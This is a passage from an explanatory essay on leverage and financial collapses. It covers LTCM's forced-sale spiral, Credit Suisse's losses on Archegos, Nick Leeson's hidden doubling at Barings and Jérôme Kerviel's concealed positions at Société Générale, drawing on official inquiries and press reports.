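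These were errors about the range of outcomes, the kind of overconfidence that makes a borrower choose too much leverage. They were ordinary in that LTCM's creditors may have used models that gave similar results. It is harder to say whether the partners were also unusually sure of themselves, because nobody outside the fund knows how much margin for error they allowed. Incentives, rather than overconfidence, could explain some of the borrowing, since higher leverage earned the partners more in returns and fees on each dollar of capital. But they were not simply gambling with other people's money, because they had a lot of their own in the fund and lost most of it.

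### How forced sales feed on themselves

A borrower can survive a wrong estimate if there is time to correct it, but leverage takes away that time. The process starts when a loss raises the borrower's leverage without any new borrowing. With $2.3 billion of equity, LTCM would have had to cut its assets from $125 billion to about $58 billion to return to leverage of 25 to 1.

Lenders then demand more cash or collateral through margin calls. LTCM's lenders also began valuing its positions at what a hurried sale might bring, which led to larger margin calls on the same holdings. A fund that has run out of cash has to close positions to meet these calls.

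The sales push prices down further. Suppose a fund keeps its leverage at *L*, and its assets fall in value by a small fraction *x*. To return to *L*, it must sell a fraction (*L* − 1)*x* of its holdings. If selling everything would push the price down by a fraction *k*, this sale pushes it down by *k*(*L* − 1)*x*, and that loss requires another sale. Each round is therefore about *k*(*L* − 1) times the size of the one before.

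With leverage of 25 and *k* of 1%, that factor is 0.24. An initial fall of 0.1% grows to about 0.13% and stops there, so the fund loses a little over 3% of its equity instead of 2.5%. If three other funds of the same size hold the same assets and follow the same rule, the four together sell four times as much. The factor rises to 0.96, and at first each round is almost as large as the one before. The funds have less to sell each time, so the fall stops at about 0.8%, and each fund loses nearly a fifth of its equity.

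This is why crowded trades are dangerous to leveraged owners. A fund may know how much its own sales move the market and still badly misjudge its risk, because that risk also depends on what other investors hold and how much they have borrowed. The example is simplified. Real funds keep spare cash and do not sell after every small fall, and patient buyers may step in when prices get low enough.

In September 1998 such buyers were scarce. Most major trading firms had lost money in August and were cutting their own risk, so firms that would normally have bought from LTCM were selling too. This hurt LTCM whether or not they held identical positions. Its size made things worse, because in a few futures markets it held well over a tenth of all outstanding contracts.

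### A wrong view or too large a bet?

In LTCM's defence, many of its trades might have paid off if it could have held them, since two bonds with nearly the same payments should end up at nearly the same price. Its creditors put in $3.6 billion to keep the portfolio going, which suggests they thought it was worth more held than sold off quickly. This is weak evidence, because they were also protecting their own positions from the damage a sudden sale would do.

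If the defence is right and every gap eventually closed, LTCM was correct about where prices would end up. But its choice of leverage depended on a separate judgement about how far prices could move against it first, and that judgement was wrong. At 25 to 1, a temporary loss of 4% is enough for ruin. LTCM bet too much for the same reason as a currency trader who underestimates volatility.

The payout of December 1997 gives a rough sense of how much the leverage mattered. The fund's capital fell by about $4.4 billion between January and the rescue, if the fund is valued on the rescue's terms. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion and suffered the same losses, it would have had about $3.1 billion left, even if the partners' opinions about bonds had been no better. It might still have needed help, but it would have had far more time to find it, and it would probably have lost less because lenders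 would have had less reason to press.

The partners' bet left no room for error in their estimate of the odds, which was based on a few years of data. They have some grounds for saying they were unlucky, since one terrible month cannot show what the true odds were. They could also argue that anyone who prepares for every conceivable crisis will never invest, and the Working Group accepts that policies that push the chance of failure close to zero would also discourage useful trading.

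A similar sequence happened in 2026 at Arini Capital Management, a firm that invests in the debt of troubled companies. Its main fund lost 32% in ten months, according to Realtid's *”Underbarnets” miljardras*, a Swedish article drawing on Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. Arini admitted to investors that it had underestimated the turbulence in the lowest-rated bonds, but said it remained confident in its core positions. It was still selling large blocks of bonds, after its banks had demanded more collateral.

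A buyer with cash can profit from a forced sale. That summer the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell shares in a hurry, and its larger rival Citadel bought them at a discount. By late August, Citadel had resold most of them at a large profit, as Knab reported in *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (2026). The profit may have come from the discount rather than a recovery in prices, so it does not prove that Situational Awareness had been right.

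### How lenders supply leverage

Nobody can borrow 25 times their capital unless lenders agree. If a lender requires a client to put up a fraction *m* of a position, the client's leverage on it is at most 1/*m*. A 20% margin allows leverage of 5 to 1, and a 5% margin allows 20 to 1. In 1998, lenders' margin requirements were the only limit on a hedge fund's leverage, because regulators did not restrict its borrowing.

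LTCM had about 75 counterparties that financed its securities and about 50 for privately negotiated derivatives. Most held collateral for what the fund already owed them, but few had enough to cover what it might owe after a sharp move in prices. Each firm limited its own dealings with LTCM, but none had an effective limit on the total. They accepted balance sheets and income statements that revealed little about the fund's risks because its partners were well regarded, its record was strong, and the business was profitable. Since the firms all relied on the same reputation and the same limited accounts, having dozens of them added little independent scrutiny.

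The lender's position is also lopsided, because the bank earns interest and fees if the client does well but can lose a large part of the position if the client fails. This gives the bank a reason to be stricter about risk than its client, but the employee who sets the terms may be rewarded for this year's fees, and a default may never come.

After LTCM, lenders tightened their terms, and the Working Group warned that even painful lessons are forgotten over time. In March 2021 Credit Suisse, then one of the world's largest banks, lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos.

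### Total return swaps

The client was Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's family office, which invested his private fortune rather than outside investors' money. Hwang had previously run a hedge fund that pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Archegos then started with roughly $500 million and had $9.8 billion by mid-December 2020. It made large bets on a few stocks, mostly through total return swaps.

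Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) explains these contracts with an example. A client wants the gains and losses on $25,000 of a company's shares and gives the bank $5,000 as initial margin. If the shares rise to $28,000, the bank pays the client $3,000, and if they fall to $22,000, the client pays the bank $3,000. The client also pays interest. To protect itself, the bank buys $25,000 of the shares, so that its gains on them cover what it owes on the swap.

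The client has leverage of 5 to 1 without owning any shares. The bank has no stake in the share price as long as the client can pay. If the client defaults after a fall, the bank is left with shares worth less than it paid for them and only the initial margin to cover the difference. Swaps like these were exempt from public reporting, so one bank could not look up what a client had bought through another.

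Archegos's swaps were also risky for the bank because leverage rose when share prices rose, without anyone making a new decision. If the shares in the example rise to $30,000, the bank owes the client a $5,000 gain, which the client can withdraw in cash. The initial margin stays at $5,000, which is now only 16.7% of the position, so leverage has risen from 5 to 6. At LTCM, by contrast, leverage rose when prices fell.

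The withdrawn cash could also serve as margin for more purchases. Credit Suisse paid Archegos nearly $1.13 billion of such gains between October and December 2020. At a margin of 7.5%, that could support another $15 billion of swaps, at Credit Suisse or anywhere else with similar terms.

### Limits that nobody enforced

Until 2019 Archegos had posted margins of 15% to 25% on its swaps. That year it asked Credit Suisse for a lower margin, saying that another broker offered better terms, and the bank agreed to 7.5%. The decision was defensible at the time because Archegos's swaps were mainly bets that prices would fall, while its ordinary share account with the bank held bets that they would rise, so the two partly offset each other. The bank's analysts calculated that the combined margin was almost three times what the bank would lose in a severe market fall. The bank also kept the right to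 demand more margin.

By the end of February 2020 Archegos was clearly betting on rising prices overall, so the reason for the low margin, though sensible at the time, no longer applied. Credit Suisse did not restore the old rate. In September the average margin on the swaps was 5.9%, which allows leverage of about 17 to 1.

Credit Suisse's own systems detected the danger. The bank had two main limits on what it could lose if Archegos failed. The first capped a statistical estimate of potential exposure at $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimate had reached almost $530 million. Staff discounted it because the bank had recently changed how it calculated the figure and they did not trust the results. Their distrust was an understandable reason to look for a better estimate, but it did not justify doing nothing. The second limit capped the loss in a hypothetical market crash at $250 million.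 In July 2020 the projected loss was $828 million.

The business side argued that the crash scenario was too harsh, and the risk department agreed to use a milder one called "Bad Week". Even under that scenario, Archegos was at nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million.

People at the bank objected. The credit analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the unit managing day-to-day client risk lacked reliable staff and was run by a salesperson still learning the job. The previous head had died unexpectedly, and his replacement had spent years selling the bank's services to clients, including Archegos. A senior committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline and did not discuss it again for nearly six months.

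In February 2021 the risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion of margin. The business side refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Engineers calculated that the rules already in force for Archegos's ordinary share account would require $3 billion more if the bank applied them to the swaps. The head of the client risk unit asked for a gentler formula, which came to about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the resulting proposal. On 8 March the committee decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if there was no progress within about a week.

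Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid back $2.4 billion of excess margin that Archegos had left on deposit. It also renewed $13 billion of positions for two years, mostly at the 7.5% rate and apparently by mistake. This made no difference, because Archegos defaulted two weeks later.

The directors who investigated found no fraud, illegal conduct or ill intent among the bank's staff. They found that the bank had the necessary controls and had used them to identify the risk, but had failed to respond properly. These findings call for some caution, because a board has an interest in finding that its employees broke no laws. But the inquiry had an outside law firm, more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records, and it criticised the bank's competence too harshly to read as a whitewash.

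It is less clear whether this counts as ordinary error. Fear of losing a profitable client is an incentive, and staff who understood the danger but accepted it for the revenue did so deliberately. The directors say that the business either ignored the risks or was not competent to see their significance. Staff cuts are another possible explanation, since each analyst had more and more clients to watch. All of these probably contributed, but the evidence does not show how much of the $5.5 billion loss each one caused.

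### The last week

Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, fell 6.7% on Monday 22 March 2021 and kept falling. On Wednesday another large holding, Tencent Music, fell 20%. Credit Suisse held over $600 million of spare margin from Archegos on Tuesday. By Thursday it was asking for more than $2.8 billion, and Archegos had no cash left. The chief executive of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled that they first heard of Archegos on Wednesday evening.

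On Thursday evening Archegos told its brokers that it had $120 billion of positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of equity. It asked them to wait while it sold slowly. They refused, and on Friday Credit Suisse declared a default and began selling.

Each broker had good reason to refuse. Prices might hold up better if all of them waited, but the first to sell would get the best price and the last would take the largest loss. LTCM's creditors solved a similar problem when the New York Fed brought them together. Archegos's brokers had no obligation to be patient. Investors later accused Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs of insider trading linked to the collapse. An American appeals court found that brokers dealing at arm's length owed Archegos no fiduciary duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025).

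Waiting might not have helped Archegos. LTCM was betting on price gaps between similar bonds, and there was a reason to expect those gaps to close. Archegos held shares that had risen steeply while it was buying them, so there was less reason to expect them to recover once it stopped.

### Hwang's own case

Hwang's conduct belongs in a different category from the bank's, because in July 2024 a jury found him guilty of market manipulation and of wire and securities fraud, among other crimes. Prosecutors had argued that he misled the banks about what Archegos held so that they would lend it more, while his lawyer had argued at trial that the trading was legal. Hwang received an 18-year sentence that November. His chief financial officer later received eight years, according to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*.

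Hwang applied for a presidential pardon in 2025, as Basil reported in *Archegos' Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). In January 2026 the application was still pending and he was free on bail while he appealed, according to Burton, Natarajan and Eom in *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b*. Law360 had described him in December 2025 as serving his sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the later, more specific report of bail.

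If the conviction stands, Archegos's borrowing is not an example of an honest misjudgement, and the bank has a partial excuse. A lender that gets false answers about a client's other positions will underestimate how many other banks may have to sell the same shares.

But the limits that Archegos breached applied only to its positions at Credit Suisse, which the bank could see in full. The bank also knew that Archegos's bets were concentrated, because Archegos had reported in December 2020 that its five largest bets on rising prices came to 175% of its capital. The credit analyst had worried that Archegos held the same shares through other brokers and that higher margins elsewhere could force it to sell. The $3 billion of extra margin that the engineers had calculated would have covered more than half of the loss, and the bank could have asked for it without knowing about any other broker's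 business.

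## Barings: one trader's growing bets on the Nikkei

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. Credit Suisse could see what Archegos held with it and did too little about the risk, but Barings' managers did not know about the positions that destroyed their bank, even though they were sending the money to pay for them. Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's futures business in Singapore, had been betting secretly on Japanese markets since 1992, and he bet more as he lost.

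Leeson's unit began trading on SIMEX, Singapore's futures exchange, on 1 July 1992. He ran both the trading and the back office, which records trades and handles payments. According to Brown and Steenbeek in *Doubling*, Barings saw no need to separate the jobs because it expected him only to carry out other people's orders. On 3 July he opened account 88888 as an error account, where a firm books mistaken trades until it can close them. Around 8 July he had the account removed from the daily reports to London.

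Leeson's official work later included arbitrage. Futures on the Nikkei 225, the main index of Japanese share prices, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and his job was to buy them where they were cheaper and sell a matching amount where they were more expensive. Singapore's contracts were half the size of Osaka's, so it took two of them to offset one in Osaka. Arbitrage earns a little on each pair of trades and depends little on whether the Nikkei rises or falls. In account 88888, however, Leeson made large bets without offsetting trades.

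The main British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), reconstructed his results. The table takes the inquiry's figures from the case study *Not Just One Man* and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

| Date | Total hidden loss | Profit Leeson reported for the period |
|---|---|---|
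| End of 1993 | £23 million | £8.8 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million | £28.5 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million | £18.6 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million | |

The group's recorded capital was about £350 million. Leeson lost £185 million in 1994, and his managers proposed paying him a $720,000 bonus for that year.

### Futures, options and London's money

A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade at a later date. The buyer does not pay that price up front. Buyer and seller each deposit margin with the exchange, and every day the exchange takes cash from whoever lost and pays it to whoever gained. A Nikkei contract in Singapore rose or fell in value by ¥500 for each point the index moved. With the Nikkei at 19,000, the contract's notional value was ¥9.5 million, and a fall of 1,000 points cost the buyer ¥500,000.

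These daily payments act as a check, because a losing trader has to keep finding cash or close the position. Leeson got around the check partly by understating what he held. Brown and Steenbeek repeat an example from a separate inquiry by the Singapore government's inspectors. Suppose that one day a client sells 30,000 contracts and account 88888 buys 27,000. SIMEX would charge margin on all 57,000, but Leeson's staff enter a fictitious sale of 26,000 by account 88888, which leaves it with only 1,000 purchases to report. SIMEX knows that Barings sold 3,000 more contracts than it bought, so it works out that 4,000 sales remain and charges margin on 5,000 contracts. The staff reverse the false entry the next morning.

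Leeson also raised cash by selling options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a set price, and a put gives the right to sell. The seller receives a premium at once and may have to pay out later. Leeson sold many straddles, which combine a call and a put with the same set price and expiry date. Suppose the set price is 19,000 and the two premiums total 1,000 points. If the Nikkei ends at 19,350, the seller pays out 350 and keeps 650. If it ends at 17,500, the seller pays out 1,500 and loses 500. The seller makes money when the market is calm but can lose several times the premium when it is turbulent.

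Leeson sold options, and the premiums offset losses he had already paid. At the end of 1993 the two matched exactly, so the account showed a balance of zero, according to *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, a set of extracts from his memoir. A year later he could not sell enough options and was ¥7.78 billion short, or about £50 million. He forged documents with scissors, glue and a fax machine to persuade the auditors that an American firm owed Barings the money.

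Leeson's largest source of cash was Barings itself. The London and Tokyo offices had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months, bringing the total to about twice the group's capital. Leeson put none of his own money into these trades. How much he could bet depended on how much London would send when he asked, and London had set no limit on that amount.

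Barings' London office believed it was paying margin on matched trades and lending to clients until they could pay. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million, and that managers had not questioned it (Hansard, 1995). From November 1994 the requests for margin money were usually round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Genuine positions would almost never need identical amounts day after day. The group treasurer noticed the split but blamed poor bookkeeping.

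### Five weeks after the Kobe earthquake

In mid-January 1995 account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures, but Leeson had sold tens of thousands of options and needed the index to stay roughly between 19,000 and 20,000. On 17 January an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan, and by Friday the 20th the Nikkei had slipped to 18,950. Leeson bought 10,814 futures that day. On Monday the index fell by 1,000 points, and those contracts alone lost about ¥5.4 billion ($54 million).

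Leeson kept buying Nikkei futures, and the account grew from 27,158 contracts on 27 January to 60,846 on 22 February. At the peak, every 100-point fall in the index cost Barings roughly $30 million.

Leeson can't have bought the futures as a hedge. The puts he had sold already lost money when the Nikkei fell, and the futures added to that exposure. To hedge, he would have had to sell futures. *Not Just One Man* leaves open whether he thought the market had overreacted or he was trying to push it back up.

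Leeson had also bet that Japanese government bonds would fall, and they rose. By the end his futures had a notional value of about $27 billion, 44 times the bank's reported capital. Nearly three-quarters of this was in bond and interest-rate contracts, whose prices usually move less than share prices, so the ratio overstates the danger.

The Singapore inspectors found that if Barings had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the total loss would have been about a quarter of its final size, and the bank could probably have absorbed it. A quarter of £927 million is about £230 million, which is plausible because the loss was already £208 million at the new year, and the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that at one point in early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the new year.

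*Not Just One Man* takes the bleaker view that the bank was bound to fail from the end of January, when Leeson held about 30,000 Nikkei contracts. But Barings could still have closed that position at a loss. Most of the eventual loss came from keeping the position and then doubling it. Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled*, puts the losses of the last three weeks at £547 million, including £144 million on a single day.

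### Why doubling looks like skill

Suppose a gambler bets 1 unit on a fair coin toss, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win. After three losses, the gambler is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and bets 8 on the next toss. The first win always leaves the gambler 1 unit ahead. With enough money for ten rounds, the gambler has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of winning 1 unit and a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten bets, a total of 1,023 units.

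For a gambler who can fund *n* rounds, the average result is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right)\times 1-\frac{1}{2^n}\times\left(2^n-1\right)=0$$

so more funding does not improve the bet. It makes the failure rarer and larger in equal measure. The last column below shows how often someone who repeats the whole sequence 250 times, about once every working day for a year, would never fail.

| Rounds funded | Loss if all fail | Chance of failure each time | Chance of a perfect year |
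|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 32 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 | 78% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1 in 32,768 | 99% |

An employer who funds ten rounds will probably see 250 wins and no losses in a year. This record is very weak evidence of ability, because a trader who could not lose would always have a perfect year, and one who doubles the bet after each loss has one 78% of the time. It should barely change the employer's view of which one it has hired. If the employer responds by providing more money, the next year is even more likely to look perfect, and the eventual loss is larger.

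Real bets also have costs. A gambler who can fund *n* rounds stakes *n* units on average in each sequence, because round *k* has a probability of 1/2^(*k*−1) and a stake of 2^(*k*−1). If every bet costs 1% of the stake, funding ten rounds instead of five doubles the average cost.

Doubling in a falling market also tempts people because a partial recovery can erase the whole loss. Someone who buys one contract at 19,000, another at 18,000 and two more at 17,000 has paid 17,750 on average, so they break even if the index climbs back to 17,750. But if it falls another 1,000 points, they lose four times as much as they did on the first 1,000-point fall.

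Brown and Steenbeek argue that doubling produces high, steady returns until the disaster, so the trader becomes too important to stop. Leeson's reputation fits that pattern, but it came mostly from false reports. His true results were poor in every year, and he falsified the ones London saw. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts from the official arbitrage account at 18,950, but the books showed a price of 19,019. The change moved ¥240 million of apparent profit into the arbitrage account, which London watched.

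Doubling may have misled Leeson himself, because until October 1993 he always recovered his losses. In July 1993 a rising market turned a hidden loss of £6 million into a profit, and he wrote that he had done it "simply by holding my nerve". He was using account 88888 again the following Monday. Nearly everyone who tries doubling in the coin example also finds at first that it works.

### Did the trading data show doubling?

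Brown and Steenbeek looked for signs of doubling in SIMEX's daily trading volume. A trader who has bet on a rise and doubles after losses will buy heavily after prices fall, but has no such reason to buy after they rise. Brown and Steenbeek estimated how well Leeson had done each day by subtracting the return on Japanese government bond futures from the return on Nikkei futures. They then compared each estimate with the next day's volume, treating good and bad days separately.

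From November 1994 until the collapse, when a bad day was one percentage point worse for Leeson, volume the next day was about 4,400 Nikkei contracts higher on average, on a base of nearly 26,000. The size of his gains on good days had no significant link with the next day's volume, and the difference between good and bad days was statistically significant. Between July and October 1994, neither good nor bad days had a significant link with volume.

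This supports the doubling theory, but less firmly than it first appears. The estimated response to bad days was almost as large in the earlier period, at about 4,000 contracts, but was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Most of the change between periods was in the response to good days. Larger gains were followed by lower volume the next day in the earlier period and by higher volume in the later one, though neither estimate was precise. A market in which everybody trades more after a big move in either direction could produce a similar pattern.

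The same test on government bond futures showed no sign of doubling. Brown and Steenbeek attribute this to other traders' activity in the bond futures market. That is not very convincing, because Leeson was even more dominant there, ending up with at least 85% of the outstanding March and June bond contracts, compared with 49% and 24% for the Nikkei. He may not have chased his losses in bonds, or total volume may be a poor way to detect one trader's behaviour.

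Leeson's own positions are better evidence. Brown and Steenbeek compared his net position with his running gain or loss, using the Singapore inspectors' daily records from 25 January to 24 February 1995. His position grew as his losses grew, a relationship significant at the 1% level. He made net sales only when he was ahead, and those sales were modest.

These records cover one month in a falling market, and a trader who kept buying for any reason would have left similar ones. Leeson defended his purchases as an attempt to move prices. While he was buying, Nikkei futures became slightly more expensive in Singapore than in Osaka, by an average of just over half an index point. But a gap of nearly half a point remained from March to July, after he had gone. The records are convincing evidence that he bet more as he lost, but they can't show whether he was trying to win the money back, prop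 up the index, or both.

### Was it fraud or error?

Leeson pleaded guilty to two charges of fraud and forgery in December 1995, and a Singapore court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. The Independent reported that he had also told staff to shred copies of the account's records. These acts were deliberate, not ordinary errors. Leeson also had no authority to make his bets, unlike LTCM's partners, who were entitled to make the bets that lost their money.

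Leeson's own account gives the concealment a more innocent beginning, in which he covered up a colleague's mistake out of kindness. According to *The man who broke the queen's bank*, the Irish Times' review of his memoir, a new trader called Kim Wong sold contracts that a client had ordered her to buy on a hectic Friday, 17 July. Auburn University's *Nick Leeson* quotes his description of finding a sale note for twenty contracts with no matching purchase. The mistake cost £20,000. Leeson's boss wanted to sack her, so Leeson hid the loss in account 88888.

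The dates do not fit this story. The review gives the year as 1994, but 17 July fell on a Friday in 1992. By then Leeson had already removed the account from London's reports. The Singapore inspectors found so many trades in the account's first month that it could never have been intended only for errors. Wong may well have made the mistake, but it can't explain concealment that came before it. By the end of September 1992 the account had lost S$8.8 million, about £3 million at the time and roughly 150 times the cost of her mistake. Brown and Steenbeek add that in 1993 Leeson used the account mainly to create profits elsewhere and build his reputation.

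Leeson's growing bets are better candidates for ordinary error. Davis observes that traders with badly losing positions often increase their bets, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people take more risk while a loss is still on paper. Barings was paying these losses in cash every day, so they were not paper losses for the bank. But Leeson had not yet had to admit them to anyone, which may have affected him in the same way. He also wrote in his memoir that in 1993 he had become "increasingly sure" that doubling would pay off, which would be overconfidence if the memoir is honest.

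A less forgiving explanation is that by late 1994, betting more could have been a sensible gamble for Leeson at the bank's expense. He faced dismissal and probably prison if anyone found the account, whether it had lost £200 million or £800 million. Another loss would have made little difference to him, while a large enough win might have saved him. That would be moral hazard, with his freedom at stake instead of shares. The British inquiry could not establish his motives, partly because he declined to cooperate, and the evidence does not settle the question.

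Ordinary error is easier to see among Leeson's managers. They believed that a nearly riskless business could keep earning huge profits, although richer rivals could have copied it. One called Leeson a "turbo arbitrageur". He nominally had several bosses, and each could suppose that another was watching him. His two supervisors in Singapore told the inquiry that they did not feel operationally responsible for him. People commonly trust a successful colleague and assume that somebody else has checked. Acting on those assumptions, the managers released more money than the bank owned, and Leeson could not have held his positions without it.

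Bonuses may have made the managers less curious. Brown and Steenbeek cite Kane and DeTrask's suggestion that managers may have known about the positions and let Leeson keep betting because it was their only hope, but the British inquiry found that the managers were unaware of the true position. Singapore's investigators dropped their inquiries into four men, including two of Leeson's supervisors, because they lacked grounds for charges.

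### What leverage adds to failed controls

The British inquiry blamed management more than derivatives. It found that futures and options let Leeson take much larger risks, but that Barings fell because he could act without authority or detection. The Independent quotes its verdict that the failed controls were "of the most basic kind". Lord Eatwell, an opposition peer, went further, arguing in the House of Lords that the collapse required concealed trading, failed management and failed regulation together (Hansard, 1995).

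In August 1994 internal auditors warned of "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that Leeson give up four duties, including supervision of the back office. A manager in Singapore promised that Leeson would do so immediately, but Leeson kept all four. On 11 January 1995 SIMEX wrote to Barings about a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, and the same manager let Leeson draft the reply. Details of the margin calls had reached the London securities business every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. The Bank of England had also relaxed a rule that required Barings to give notice before taking on any exposure above 25% of its capital, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit.

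The controls were bad throughout, but for most of that time they did not threaten the bank. By the end of June 1994, after two years of almost no supervision, Leeson had lost about £116 million. Barings lost another £92 million in the second half of that year and then £619 million in eight weeks. The losses accelerated because the positions had become far larger, while supervision was little worse than before.

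A comparison helps separate the effect of leverage from that of failed controls. Suppose Leeson had still been unsupervised in 1995 but had to buy Japanese shares outright with the £742 million that Davis says Barings advanced to him. The Nikkei fell about 7% between 20 January and 23 February, from 18,950 to 17,580, so he would have lost about £54 million. Together with the £208 million lost in earlier years, this would have hurt the bank badly without using up its capital. The comparison is crude, because much of the money from London went to cover losses, and the £619 million loss was partly on bonds and options. Still, failed controls alone do not explain how a 7% fall in share prices could bankrupt a bank that thought it had no bet on them.

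Leverage also left Barings less time to fix its controls. The bank was reorganising its risk management when it collapsed, and a few more months might have been enough if the losses had kept growing at their 1994 pace. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that statistical reports will not generally warn supervisors early about trading losses, because positions can change so fast.

Barings set no limit on the total size of each side of Leeson's arbitrage trades, because it believed that the two sides cancelled out. It also set no limit on the cash it sent to Singapore. Either limit could have stopped him from doubling his bets again, even if nobody in London knew about account 88888.

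## Société Générale: a 49 billion euro position on one desk

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, made his largest bet just after a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion, whereas Leeson had bet more as he lost. By Friday 18 January 2008, Kerviel held €49 billion of futures on European share indices, on a desk with a limit of €125 million. The bank sold the futures over the next three trading days and lost €6.4 billion on them. The earlier profit reduced its net loss to €4.9 billion.

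The most detailed account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), which the bank's General Inspection department completed in May. An interim version had appeared in February with the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The inspectors had trading records, emails and recorded phone calls, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed their work. But the inspectors worked for the bank, one side of the dispute, and could not question everyone involved.

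### From €15 million to €49 billion

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and worked in the middle office, which records and checks trades, before becoming a trader. His desk dealt in turbo warrants, which give clients leverage. Suppose a share index stands at 7,500. A client pays about 500 for a warrant, the bank puts up the other 7,000 to buy the underlying asset, and the client gains or loses as if they owned all of it. If the index falls to 7,000, the warrant expires.

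Kerviel's job was to quote prices for these warrants and hedge them, so that the bank earned a margin whichever way the market moved. From July 2007 he also bought rival banks' warrants when they looked too cheap and sold futures against them. Neither activity required a large bet on the direction of the market.

The inspectors reconstructed the bets he hid. The last column compares each bet with the desk's €125 million limit. For the first two rows, the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

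| Period or date | Largest hidden position | Multiple of €125 million |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 to February 2006 | €15 million | 0.1 |
| Rest of 2006 | €135 million | 1.1 |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, betting on a fall | 45 |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, betting on a fall | 224 |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall | 240 |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise | 392 |

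Kerviel's early bets were mostly on individual shares. In 2007 he moved to index futures, mainly on Germany's DAX. He closed his first large position in August, built another from September, and had closed that by 31 December, leaving no hidden index bets. On 2 January he started buying, and within thirteen trading days his position reached €49 billion. He added an average of about €3.8 billion a day, thirty times the desk's limit.

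The €6.4 billion loss was about 13% of the position. The same percentage loss on a €125 million position would have been €16 million.

Kerviel has blamed the loss on panic selling by the bank. The total loss is not enough to tell whether he is right, because it combines what the futures lost while he held them with what they lost during the sale. Selling €49 billion of futures in three days while markets were falling probably did push prices down. But if the bank had waited, it would have kept a bet it had never chosen to make, and a further 10% fall would have cost it more than €4 billion.

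### How a large profit can mislead

Kerviel's 2007 profit followed a period of apparent losses. From late April to late June, according to Société Générale's interim report, he made false entries showing gains that averaged about €138 million, presumably to cover real losses. His hidden position grew fivefold between the end of March and the end of June, so he may have been chasing losses. From August he used false entries to hide gains instead. Like Leeson in 1993, he had apparently held on through a bad period and come out ahead.

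Kerviel's €1.5 billion profit was enormous because his position was €30 billion. The gain was only about 5%, which would have been €750,000 on the €15 million he risked in 2005. The size of the profit was therefore not strong evidence of skill.

His record in index futures that year also came down to roughly two big bets. If one trader in ten can call the market's direction 60% of the time and the rest are guessing, two correct calls in a row raise the chance that a trader is one of the good ones from 10% to about 14%. The amount of money won should not raise it further, because leverage multiplies the gains from a lucky guess as much as those from a skilful one. Someone who has just made €1.5 billion might still take the amount as further evidence of skill.

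Winnings can also make people more willing to take risks because they treat the money as a cushion, which economists call the house-money effect. It fits the behavior of the online gamblers Chen and colleagues studied, who raised their stakes after wins. If Kerviel thought this way, he had less of a cushion than it seemed, because a 5% move against him would have used up the year's profit when his position was €30 billion, and a 3% move would have done so at €49 billion.

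The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel embezzled money, but they did find that hidden bets had raised his official results and so the bonus he could expect. He declared €43 million of trading earnings for 2007, six times his 2006 figure. He had received a €60,000 bonus for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007, and got €300,000.

Overconfidence would explain Kerviel's €49 billion bet in January better than a bonus or a need for concealment, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. A bonus does not explain the size of his bets very well, because he could expect a reward only for the profit he declared, and his hidden profit was about 35 times as large. Unlike Leeson at the end of 1994, he could stop without admitting a ruinous loss, since he had closed his index bets and was far ahead. He still had to hide the profit, because reporting it would have shown how he had made it, but this gave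 him no reason to bet €49 billion.

*פרשיית קרוויאל*, a profile on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, retells Kerviel's own story, which starts with a bet in 2005 that shares in the insurer Allianz would fall. The bet made €500,000 within minutes. He says he lost his sense of what money was worth, and that each year's profit became the next year's minimum target. He has an interest in blaming pressure from the bank, but the inspectors' findings support part of his story. In July 2005 his manager discovered an uncovered Allianz position of around €10 million and gave him only an informal reprimand. If Kerviel's account of the win is also true, he learned early that an unauthorised bet could make a lot of money and bring little punishment if discovered.

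### A limit on net positions

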